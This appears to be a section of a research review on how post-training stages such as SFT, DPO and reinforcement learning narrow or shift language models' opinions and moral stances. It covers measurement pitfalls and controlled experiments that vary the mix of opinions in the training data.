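Letter probabilities cover only the first token of a reply, and a tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer the model wrote, using six tuned models and 414 Pew questions on public issues. The two differed 66.2 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and 13.3 percent for the 70-billion version.

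Refusals explained only some of the disagreement. The smaller Llama model refused to answer up to 51.4 percent of the time, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found refusals rare. Wang and colleagues saw the most refusals in open models trained not to express opinions on sensitive issues. For five of the six models, written answers were more consistent than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

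Examples in the prompt can also distort first-token readings. The largest Llama model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", compared with 32 percent when the prompt had an instruction to start with a single letter and no example. Sorensen and colleagues' prompts use randomly chosen example answers, which avoid favouring one letter but could also lead a base model to continue the pattern by answering at random.

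In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of obtaining answers from ten tuned models, using political surveys from the United States and Germany. They changed the labels and order of the options and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when answers came from first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote a free answer and then matched it to an option.

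Asking a model to state percentages also gives different results from measuring the probability it assigns to each answer letter. In three tuned models that Liu and colleagues tested, the answer with the highest stated percentage was also the most probable letter on only 56 to 68 percent of questions. SimBench's comparisons of base and tuned models also switch between these two methods.

Using the same format for both models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Base models continue plain text, while tuned models are trained to use a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Both can process plain text, but *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows that testing a tuned model this way can misrepresent it. The study gave models moral scenarios in which they either acted as a character or judged what the character should do. It then subtracted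 the probability that a model assigned to the wrong option when judging from the probability it assigned to that option when acting.

With no incentive to misbehave, the tuned OLMo 3 7B scored −0.038 in plain text and +0.055 in its chat template, so it seemed to act better than it judged in one format and worse in the other. These figures come from different sets of scenarios, but the SFT version showed the same reversal on a shared set of 310. In plain text, the tuned model put at least half of its probability on the answer letters in only 242 of 397 scenarios, compared with 359 for the base model. Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B did not show the reversal, so researchers need to check the effect of format for each model.

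### What base models' answers still show

Base models' answers are not entirely noise. Random answering pulls a model's stances toward neutral, yet the stances of OLMo 3's base model correlated strongly with those in its pretraining text. Sorensen and colleagues also found some information about opinion in base models' answers, using a test with reassigned probabilities. Base models respond well to examples of a perspective in the prompt, which would be hard if they had learned nothing about that perspective.

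A model that answers multiple-choice questions at random may still express opinions in prose. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues criticize the multiple-choice method. Near-uniform answers to such questions don't show that the training text was balanced or that the model learned no opinions.

The evidence that base models reflect public opinion is stronger for which side of an issue is more popular than for how many people hold the minority view. A model could favour the more popular side of every issue and still give a view held by 5 percent of people a probability of 2 percent or 15 percent. The strong suppression and corpus explanations predict different values for this probability.

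### A fair test

A fair comparison would put each answer in each position equally often, for both the base and the tuned model. For ordered scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", researchers can reverse the scale in half of the prompts, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. They should report both the average and how much the answers change with the order. A model that splits 50/50 between two answers in either order has the same average as one that switches from 80/20 to 20/80 when the order is reversed, but only the second model's answers depend on the labels.

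The formats should also match as closely as possible. Researchers could give both models the same plain-text prompt, test the tuned model again in its chat template, and have the same classifier label written answers from both. A difference that appears in only one format could come from the format itself. Reblitz-Richardson's study suggests two further checks:

- **Probability on the options.** The study set aside plain-text results in which the answer letters together received less than half of the probability. Without such a rule, rescaling can turn a tiny amount of probability into what looks like a full distribution of opinion.
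- **A known effect.** The study instructed tuned models to choose the wrong option and confirmed that their measured choices moved by about 0.5 or more. An opinion test could begin with text whose author plainly holds the minority view. If the probability of that view barely rises, the test may be unable to detect the view even in a model that has learned it.

Finally, the test should check whether the model gives probability to views people hold. Across many questions, a base model that has learned about rare opinions should give more probability to answers chosen by 10 percent of people than to those chosen by 1 percent, while a noisy model would give both about the same.

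Researchers could also add a decoy, a plausible-sounding answer that almost nobody holds, such as that eating meat is wrong only for people over 40. In the earlier example, a decoy would make four options, and 10 percent noise would give each 2.5 percent. The minority view's measured share would then be 0.9 × 2 + 2.5, or 4.3 percent. If the decoy receives 2.5 percent, researchers can infer the noise, correct for it and recover the view's 2 percent share of the text. This assumes that noise falls equally on all options, which is more plausible after shuffling, and that the decoy isn't so odd that even a noisy model rarely picks it.

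## Open-ended answers before and after each stage of post-training

People usually ask a chat assistant questions in their own words and get written replies, rather than choosing from lettered options. Comparing written replies from before and after post-training avoids the bias toward the answer labelled A, but researchers then have to decide which differences between replies are differences of opinion. Such comparisons have also produced the strongest evidence against the suppression explanation, because a tuned model may combine in one reply the views that its base model spreads over several replies.

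### Several views in one answer

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can represent a range of opinion. With distributional pluralism, the model's answers vary across samples in proportion to the views in a population. With Overton pluralism, each answer describes the whole range of reasonable views. The name refers to the Overton window, the set of positions a society considers acceptable in public debate.

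Suppose a base model answers the question about eating meat 100 times. It condemns eating meat in 5 answers, calls it acceptable in 40 and says it isn't a moral issue in 55. After tuning, the model gives 100 nearly identical answers, each describing all three positions. It has lost its distributional pluralism, but every user now reads about the case against eating meat, compared with one in twenty before. However, Overton pluralism only requires an answer to cover the views considered reasonable. If developers consider condemnation of contraception unreasonable, an answer could leave it out and still meet that standard.

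*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares the Llama 2 7B base model with its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed subjects, including whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from each model and had GPT-4 sort them into yes, no, both and other, a category for answers that were off topic or didn't address the question. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides. The chat model's five answers to a question usually agreed with one another and were about eleven times as long as the base model's.

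To check whether tuning had removed anything useful, the researchers used 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. The researchers concluded that tuning mostly removes irrelevant text and combines the useful parts.

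This is good evidence that output can become less varied without losing views, but it is weaker evidence about rare views. Five answers will usually miss a view that the base model expresses only 5 percent of the time, so the comparison often couldn't detect the loss of such a view. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to make rare answers even rarer.

The helpfulness ratings are another weakness, because GPT-4 is itself a tuned model and might give a low rating to an answer that flatly condemns eating meat. The loss of that view would then count as an improvement in quality. The study also uses only two English datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and its disputed questions cover science as well as matters of opinion.

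A neutral answer may be a refusal, which contains no views, rather than a balanced account. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 that developers use for SFT. Of these, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent gave a balanced account. A researcher who records only whether an answer is neutral could therefore mistake refusal for pluralism. The Llama 2 study avoided this problem by counting non-answers separately.

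The Llama 2 researchers also tested whether prompts alone could make the base model write like the chat model. Their best prompts included sample answers from the chat model and hints about the content of the reply they wanted to match. They measured similarity by shared words, where a score of 1 means the two answers use identical sets of words. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base-model answers scored 0.33 against a chat-model answer, while two chat-model answers scored 0.34 against each other. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

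Tuning therefore seems to select from answers the base model could already write. If so, it can't supply a view missing from the pretraining text. But the prompts revealed some of the answers' content, so the test shows little about how often the base model would produce such answers on its own.

### The loss at each stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

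The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Another model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors. It is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the answers become less alike.

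One task used 500 prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries asked language models questions, many about contested values. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, PRISM | Instruct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | −75 | −65 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | −3 | −11 |
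| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 | 22 | 22 |

On PRISM, both lines lost 78 percent of their semantic diversity, mostly during SFT. Across all tasks, however, SFT cut the Instruct line's diversity by 38 percent, and DPO then cut what remained by another 37 percent.

The Instruct figures need careful interpretation because the developers started the model's SFT from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had already lost most of its diversity by then. The second round of SFT, on another 2.2 million examples, increased diversity. On PRISM, it rose from 0.100 to 0.141, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

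Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data explain the difference. Two related models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. However, the two lines also differ in starting point and in whether the examples contain reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the data's effect. Both lines also ended with nearly the same diversity, so the breadth of the SFT data may have affected when diversity fell more than how far it fell.

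Writing out the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. When the researchers made the finished Think model answer PRISM prompts without reasoning first, the diversity of its answers was 0.102, compared with 0.091 when it reasoned.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and 90 to 98 percent on PRISM, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. But their training rewarded tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, not moral answers that raters liked. They had also changed less than the finished Think model. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the base model's 56 percent, while the Think model solved 93 percent. Reinforcement learning on raters' moral preferences could reduce diversity much more.

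Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that diversity fell at every stage in the earlier OLMo 2 7B. They measured diversity by giving a base model several answers to the same prompt and calculating how surprising the last one still was after the others, with less weight for incoherent text. Their prompts were general and creative requests, not moral questions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that SFT and reward-based training affect the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of finished answers differently. Which stage appears to reduce diversity more can therefore depend on the measure.

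### Wording, errors and moral positions

A model can vary its wording without varying its moral position. Karouzos and colleagues also measured lexical diversity, which compares the number of distinct word sequences with the number expected by chance. On PRISM, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model and 0.70 in the finished Instruct model. Judged by wording alone, the variety of the answers would appear to have roughly tripled during post-training.

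Semantic diversity is more relevant, but it also reflects topic, format and whether the model answered the question. For example, a base model might give 16 answers to the question about meat. Twelve take the same position and are 0.1 apart, while four are off topic and 0.9 from every other answer. The average distance is 0.46, which is higher than the real base model's score of 0.41 on PRISM, although the answers contain only one moral view. Replacing the four off-topic answers with relevant ones like the other twelve would lower the score to 0.1 without losing any opinion.

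The measure can also fall only slightly when a minority view disappears. Suppose 15 answers call eating meat acceptable and one condemns it. If answers on the same side are 0.1 apart and answers on opposite sides are 0.3 apart, the score is 0.125. Removing the dissenting view lowers it only to 0.1.

Karouzos and colleagues came closer to comparing positions by using a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09 and the finished Think model 1.04, so the Think model's answers still contradicted one another despite their similar content. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions were real differences in stance or incoherence. The Instruct model scored 0.93 after SFT, 0.97 after DPO and 0.95 at the end, so on this measure, too, the loss came before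 preference tuning.

Some of the lost variety came from the removal of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity again among correct answers only. In a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, compared with 57 to 64 percent in mathematics and less than 10 percent in one of the two coding tests. Tuning can therefore both make correct answers more alike and remove wrong ones, in proportions that depend on the task.

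Doing the same calculation for PRISM would require deciding which moral answers are errors. Some of what was lost there was probably poor writing, since GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished models' answers to the base model's in more than 80 percent of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect narrowing but can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

### Changes in stance during training

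To track stances directly, Bhatia and colleagues selected 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points during training, they sampled five answers to each question from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with 92 percent of the classifications.

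SFT changed the models' stances early. When the researchers trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

The stances in the datasets help explain the difference. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up moral stances from examples that nobody chose for that purpose. The left-leaning SFT data that Ceron and colleagues found in their audit could have a similar effect.

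Standard preference data changed stances less, though some shifts were still sizable. The researchers used DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). On UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, 27 with SimPO and 1 with DPO. On abortion, no stance moved by more than 13 points with any method.

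Most of this movement came from a drop in neutral answers. On the three topics with reported figures, opposition never fell by more than 3 points, and with DPO it rose by 6 to 10 points. Preference tuning did not remove opposing views in these runs, although SFT may have already left few of them.

To find out whether the data or the methods explained the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two preference datasets from these answers, one always marking the supportive answer as better and the other always marking the opposing one. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of the preferred stance for the Llama model already trained with SFT on WildChat.

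| Method | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −1 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
| DPO | +84 | +90 | +53 | +46 |
| SimPO | +43 | 0 | +15 | +2 |

DPO turned a mostly neutral model into a strongly one-sided one. When the preferred answers in the training data opposed abortion, the share of neutral answers on the subject fell by 85 points. Preference tuning can therefore remove positions if the preferred and rejected answers consistently take opposite sides, but in the standard datasets they usually don't.

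The table is less reliable for comparing methods. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. But they also set DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's.

PPO also had larger effects after SFT on Alpaca, where it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. The paper lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this experiment, which suggests a copying error in at least one set of results.

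### What the timing implies about suppression

On value-laden prompts, OLMo 3 lost most of its semantic diversity during SFT, and the Llama and Qwen models largely acquired their stances at that stage. For these models, both results contradict the strong suppression explanation, which predicts little change before preference tuning. The choice of SFT examples also made a difference, so a developer might preserve more views by choosing different ones. Experiments with deliberately mixed training data can test this.

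However, a loss that appears during SFT may have begun in the preference tuning of the model that wrote the training replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in WildChat, and text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single survey answer, wrote those in Alpaca. Both had already been through post-training. If preference tuning had narrowed GPT-3.5's moral answers, a base model trained to imitate them would become narrower during SFT, and anyone comparing that model's own stages would attribute none of the loss to preference tuning.

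The refusals in WildChat are probably an example, since Bhatia and colleagues trace them to GPT-3.5. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that a model loses views only through its own preference tuning, but it doesn't rule out a role for preference tuning.

Neither study tests whether models lose minority moral views through skewed training text. Both measure how far post-training moved a model from its starting point, but not how well the base model's answers represented people. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave the influence of pretraining to later work.

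### Variation between simulated people

Preference tuning may add to the loss after SFT. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared preference-tuned models with counterparts, most of which had gone through SFT but not preference tuning. All had 7 billion parameters. They had each model simulate many people and measured conceptual diversity, meaning how differently individuals understand the same thing.

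Their approach separates disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Suppose 100 simulated people each answer the question about meat twice, and 5 percent of all answers condemn eating it. In a real population, mostly the same five people would condemn it both times. If a model chooses that answer at random, different simulated people will condemn it each time, so no simulated person consistently holds the view even though the share of answers is the same.

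In one task, Murthy and colleagues asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with a word. They measured diversity by comparing the difference between one person's two answers with the differences between people. Human participants scored 15.8, and every model scored far lower. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than their counterparts without preference tuning.

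In another task, simulated people judged which animals or politicians were most alike. The researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. This probability averaged 69 percent for politicians and 43 percent for animals among human participants. It was well below that for most models, and preference tuning was associated with a further drop of 8 percentage points. Unlike people, models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Describing a different person in each prompt or raising the temperature made little difference.

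These results are consistent with further narrowing during preference tuning, but the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate its effect. Sorensen and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Gemma model, used here as the counterpart without preference tuning, as having gone through RLHF. That could help explain why the Gemma pair sometimes didn't fit the pattern. The study also provides no usable evidence about base models, because the only one tested, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of the results.

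### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied moral disagreement using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma came with about 32 judgments from other users, who said whether the behaviour was acceptable and usually why. The researchers put a rewritten version of each dilemma to ten language models, asking each model as many times as there were human judgments. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from the Reddit users.

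The GPT models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when at least 90 percent of people agreed and rose to about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas. On those dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender did not close the gap.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always sided with the majority would be 5 points off when people split 95/5 and 45 points off when they split 55/45. Its error would grow with disagreement even if it treated every minority view the same way. Each verdict also had to be either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so a model could not show Overton pluralism by describing both sides.

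Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

The models could use less common values when a prompt supplied them. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values from the human explanations and told the models to reason from those values. The average gap in verdicts fell to 8 points. The best alternative, which pooled answers from several models, had a gap of 22 points.

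The study measures the gap against one online community, Reddit users who comment on strangers' conflicts, and they don't represent the public. It also doesn't compare any base model with its tuned version, so the gap could come from the pretraining text, SFT or preference tuning.

Running the same test on open base models would help separate these causes. The test would need to include dilemmas on which most people agree, because random answers score well when opinion is evenly divided.

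## Experiments that train models on a chosen mix of opinions

Comparisons of released models can show that a view became rarer during post-training, but they can't isolate the cause. Developers change many things between a base model and an assistant, and most don't publish the mix of opinions in their data. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose that mix. They train several copies of one model on the same questions with the same settings, and change only how often each opinion appears as the right answer. If the copies differ more than repeated runs with the same mix do, the mix must be the cause. Researchers also know each opinion's share of the training data, so they can check whether a model reproduces or exaggerates that share.

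### Eleven mixes and five training paths

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports an experiment of this kind with three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The researchers selected Pew questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people who have at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). For half of the questions in each comparison, the training data included 25 rewordings of each question but not the original. It left out the other half entirely. One group's answer made up from 0 to 100 percent of the training answers, in steps of 10, and the other group's answer made up the rest.

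Every model first went through SFT. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some through both, in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight here), and training raises the probability of those that score above their average. The reward followed the mix, so if Democrats' answers made up 60 percent of the mix, the reward favoured the Democratic answer 60 percent of the time. When training had several stages, only the last used the chosen mix. Earlier stages used a 50/50 mix, and most models entered the last stage without a strong lean.

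The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match the first group's, divided by the number that match either group's. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score is from 50 percent than p, the first group's share of the training mix. It equals the agreement score minus p when p is above 50 percent, and p minus the agreement score when p is below 50 percent.

When 60 percent of the SFT examples gave Democrats' answers and 40 percent gave Republicans', Llama 3.1 agreed with Democrats 72 percent of the time on the questions covered in training. Republicans' answers fell to 28 percent of the model's answers. The effect was larger in a run where DPO followed SFT and 70 percent of the preferred answers came from college graduates. Llama 3.1 then agreed with graduates 97 percent of the time, and the other group's answers fell from 30 percent of the preferred answers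 to 3 percent of the model's.

The table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points. The last column gives the models' confidence after training on a 50/50 mix, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (all probability on one option).

| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Confidence at a 50/50 mix |
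|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On questions covered in training, the models leaned toward the group with more examples by more than the mix did in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups. On uncovered questions, they still leaned toward that group, but usually by less than the mix did.

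The two paths ending in GRPO amplified least. The researchers suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences in reward among the eight answers, and learns little when all eight are the same. A DPO stage beforehand makes identical answers more likely. The result may also depend on how long training lasts. The researchers used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and on average the reward favoured the answer with the larger share, so in theory the best strategy was to always give that answer.

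Amplification persisted with different random seeds, with five times as much general training data as opinion data, and when training began from instruction-tuned models. But when the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the models' lean usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned which option number to pick rather than which opinion to express. This weakens any claim that the models acquired a group's values more than it weakens the finding that they exaggerate the mix of answers in their training data.

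### Top answers and full probabilities

The agreement score counts only the most probable answer to each question, so a model that has accurately learned its training mix can appear to have amplified the majority view. For example, if a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60 percent on every question, matching its training mix, its most probable answer is always the Democratic one and its agreement score is 100 percent.

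The researchers repeated the analysis with full answer distributions and still found amplification, but the scores were lower, especially for SFT. This version can also exaggerate amplification, because it compares the model with the groups' real survey answers. If Democrats split 55/45 on a question and Republicans 45/55, a model that exactly reproduced a 60/40 training mix would lean further than the Democrats do, and its agreement score on that question would again be 100 percent.

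The confidence figures are better evidence of narrowing. At a 50/50 mix, a model that reproduced its training data would have a confidence of 0 on two-option questions and 0.5 on four-option questions. SFT models stayed below 0.25, so they still gave substantial probability to more than one answer. After DPO, confidence was about 0.7, which corresponds to a 95/5 split on a two-option question. These models still matched each group's answers about half the time, but they strongly favored one group's answer on some questions and the other group's on the rest.

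This fits the theory that ideal SFT reproduces the shares in its examples, while DPO with a small β magnifies slight differences. The study used a β of 0.1. Each question had 25 rewordings, so its preferences could not split evenly, and at that β even a 13–12 split multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

The path with the least amplification, SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, also produced the most confident models. A low amplification score therefore doesn't mean a model preserves disagreement on individual questions.

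Reasoning before answering brought the models' agreement scores on covered questions close to the training mix. The SFT and DPO examples for this test included a short written argument for the answer. Agreement with a group still rose with its share of the examples, but the models no longer exaggerated the imbalance in the examples. The researchers generated only the most likely argument for each question, so a 60/40 balance across questions doesn't show that a model would give both answers if asked the same question many times.

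### Undoing an existing lean

To test whether balanced data can correct a model that already leans, the researchers used SFT to train eleven copies of Llama 3.1, each on a different mix of Democratic and Republican answers. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. The researchers then trained each copy further on every mix.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove any lean. In all eleven copies, agreement passed 50 percent when the new mix contained between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers. The same was true for Qwen3 and OLMo 2.

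DPO on a balanced mix left each copy close to where it started. The copy trained only on Republican answers became roughly neutral when 70 percent of the preferred answers were Democratic. With GRPO, that copy kept leaning Republican even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer, probably because it almost never produced a Democratic answer to reward. Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the least reliable. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen3 copies and 8 of the OLMo 2 copies did not reach an even split with any final mix.

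The theory predicts this difference. Under DPO, evenly divided preferences leave the starting odds unchanged, whereas the optimum for SFT doesn't depend on the starting odds. So if a base model got its lean from skewed pretraining text, balanced preference data would probably leave the lean in place, while balanced SFT examples could correct it on the questions they cover. But the leans in this experiment came from SFT on 2,500 examples, and a lean that built up over trillions of tokens of pretraining may be harder to remove.

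Models also kept traces of earlier political leanings. The researchers took copies that the first stage of training had made Republican and a later stage had made Democratic, then undid half of the later stage's changes to the weights. Among the copies trained in two stages, this turned 59 percent of the Democratic answers Republican. The same procedure changed almost no answers in copies that had leaned Republican throughout.

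### Training toward one side only

Dierking and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the training signal favours one side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions:

- acceptance or questioning of authority
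- individualism or collectivism
- a preference for predictability or comfort with uncertainty
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term priorities
- indulgence or restraint

For each model, the researchers trained one copy toward each end of each dimension, or twelve copies in all. They tested the copies on questions left out of training, including every question about work or family.

The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The paper calls the starting models "base models", but it uses the term for any model before the experiment's own training. OpenAI had already post-trained the released version of GPT-4.1 mini that was used, and the Llama and Gemma models may also have been post-trained. The experiments show how one-sided training changes a model that people can already steer, which may differ from how the first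 stage of post-training changes a model fresh from pretraining.

The table gives the results of SFT on Llama 3.1. Steerability here is the share of questions on which the model followed instructions to take each side. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identified the answer that matched each side's description.

| Measure | Before training | After, new questions on trained topics | After, work | After, family |
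|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognition | 76% | 10% | 12% | 11% |

The models learned a general lean instead of memorising answers, since the loss was just as severe on topics that the training data didn't cover. The loss also occurred in all twelve copies, including those whose starting model had favoured the other side. The default changed fastest, and the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

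The models lost much less of the untrained view when they answered in their own words. A language model rated the written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is the requested side. When told to argue for the untrained side, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterward. The same trained models almost never chose that side's answer from a list. The multiple-choice results therefore overstate how much of the view the models lost. Default written answers still moved strongly toward the trained side, from 4.00 to 6.09.

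DPO showed that a model's default can collapse while the model remains steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default answers moved almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty strength. But with a β of 2, the strongest penalty, its steerability stayed above 80 percent, while with a β of 0.05 it fell below 25 percent. (The paper reports the inverse of these values.)

The RLHF runs included raters who disagreed. For each dimension, the researchers trained reward models on preferences that all favoured one side, or that split 75/25 or 55/45 across questions. With the weakest penalty, the language models took the majority side in 92 percent of default answers when preferences were unanimous and 93 percent when they split 75/25, so a minority of a quarter made no visible difference. The figure fell to 70 percent when preferences split 55/45.

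Much of that minority's influence disappeared in the reward models. After training on a 75/25 split, they scored the majority side's answer higher on at least 83 percent of the test questions in every dimension. Each training question had only one label, so the reward models apparently learned the majority's general position and applied it even to questions where the minority set the label. These RLHF figures are rougher than the SFT ones because most of the trained models put less than 40 percent of their probability on the answer letters.

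CDEval's questions concern everyday choices, such as how detailed an itinerary should be, that few people would consider moral. Dierking and colleagues therefore repeated the SFT experiment with Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The starting model already gave the liberal answer 82 percent of the time. After training toward one group or the other, the models gave that group's answer by default 93 percent of the time on average. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, a smaller fall than on CDEval, partly because it started low. Recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, whereas on CDEval it had fallen along with steerability.

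Dierking and colleagues note that their experiments do not represent deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many goals and values. Developers seldom try to train a model toward one side of every question. The experiments show how far post-training can shift a model's views when the training signal is consistent, so their relevance to released models depends on how consistent real training signals are.

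### The opinions in real training signals

Ceron and colleagues audited SFT data and found that its stances on civil rights, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights were almost always liberal. Common preference datasets are less one-sided because, as Bhatia and colleagues found, the two answers in a pair usually express similar positions. But a reward model trained on such pairs may still favour some opinions.

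*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 Pew questions. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models had broadly similar rankings of which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to Southerners and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 better than they matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

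If these rankings reflect real preferences, tuning with different reward models could disadvantage many of the same groups. But the rankings may partly reflect how evenly each group's opinions split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language models that choose almost evenly among the answer options seem to best represent groups whose opinions are evenly divided, including lower-income Americans. A reward model that scored all answers about equally would produce a similar ranking without favouring anyone's opinions.

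Converting the scores to probabilities also understates how one-sided their effect on a language model would be. If one answer scores 0.4 higher than another, the conversion gives a split of about 60/40. At a β of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, which turns equal starting probabilities into a 98/2 split. Yang's argument that reward models with the same ranking of answers produce the same outcome therefore goes too far, since the size of the gap also matters. All seven reward models date from 2023, and newer ones may favour different opinions.

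Models can also pick up a lean from training data that contains no opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, copies of Llama 3.1 with opposite leans answered common-sense, general knowledge and mathematics questions, and smaller models then trained on their answers. The smaller models acquired part of the lean. On the same opinion questions, the agreement scores of the original copies differed by 63 points on average, and those of the smaller models by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The effect is weak, but models write much of the text that developers use in post-training.

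### Crossing pretraining shares with post-training mixes

The controlled experiments show that post-training alone can remove a view almost completely from a model's multiple-choice answers. It also tends to enlarge imbalances in its own data, at least in the answers a model ranks first. A representative pretraining corpus would therefore not be enough to protect a minority view. But neither of the two main studies varied the pretraining text, so neither measures how much of the loss in real models comes from skewed pretraining text and how much from post-training. Liu and colleagues' experiment with eleven mixes also could not measure the base models' opinions, because those models nearly always picked the first option.

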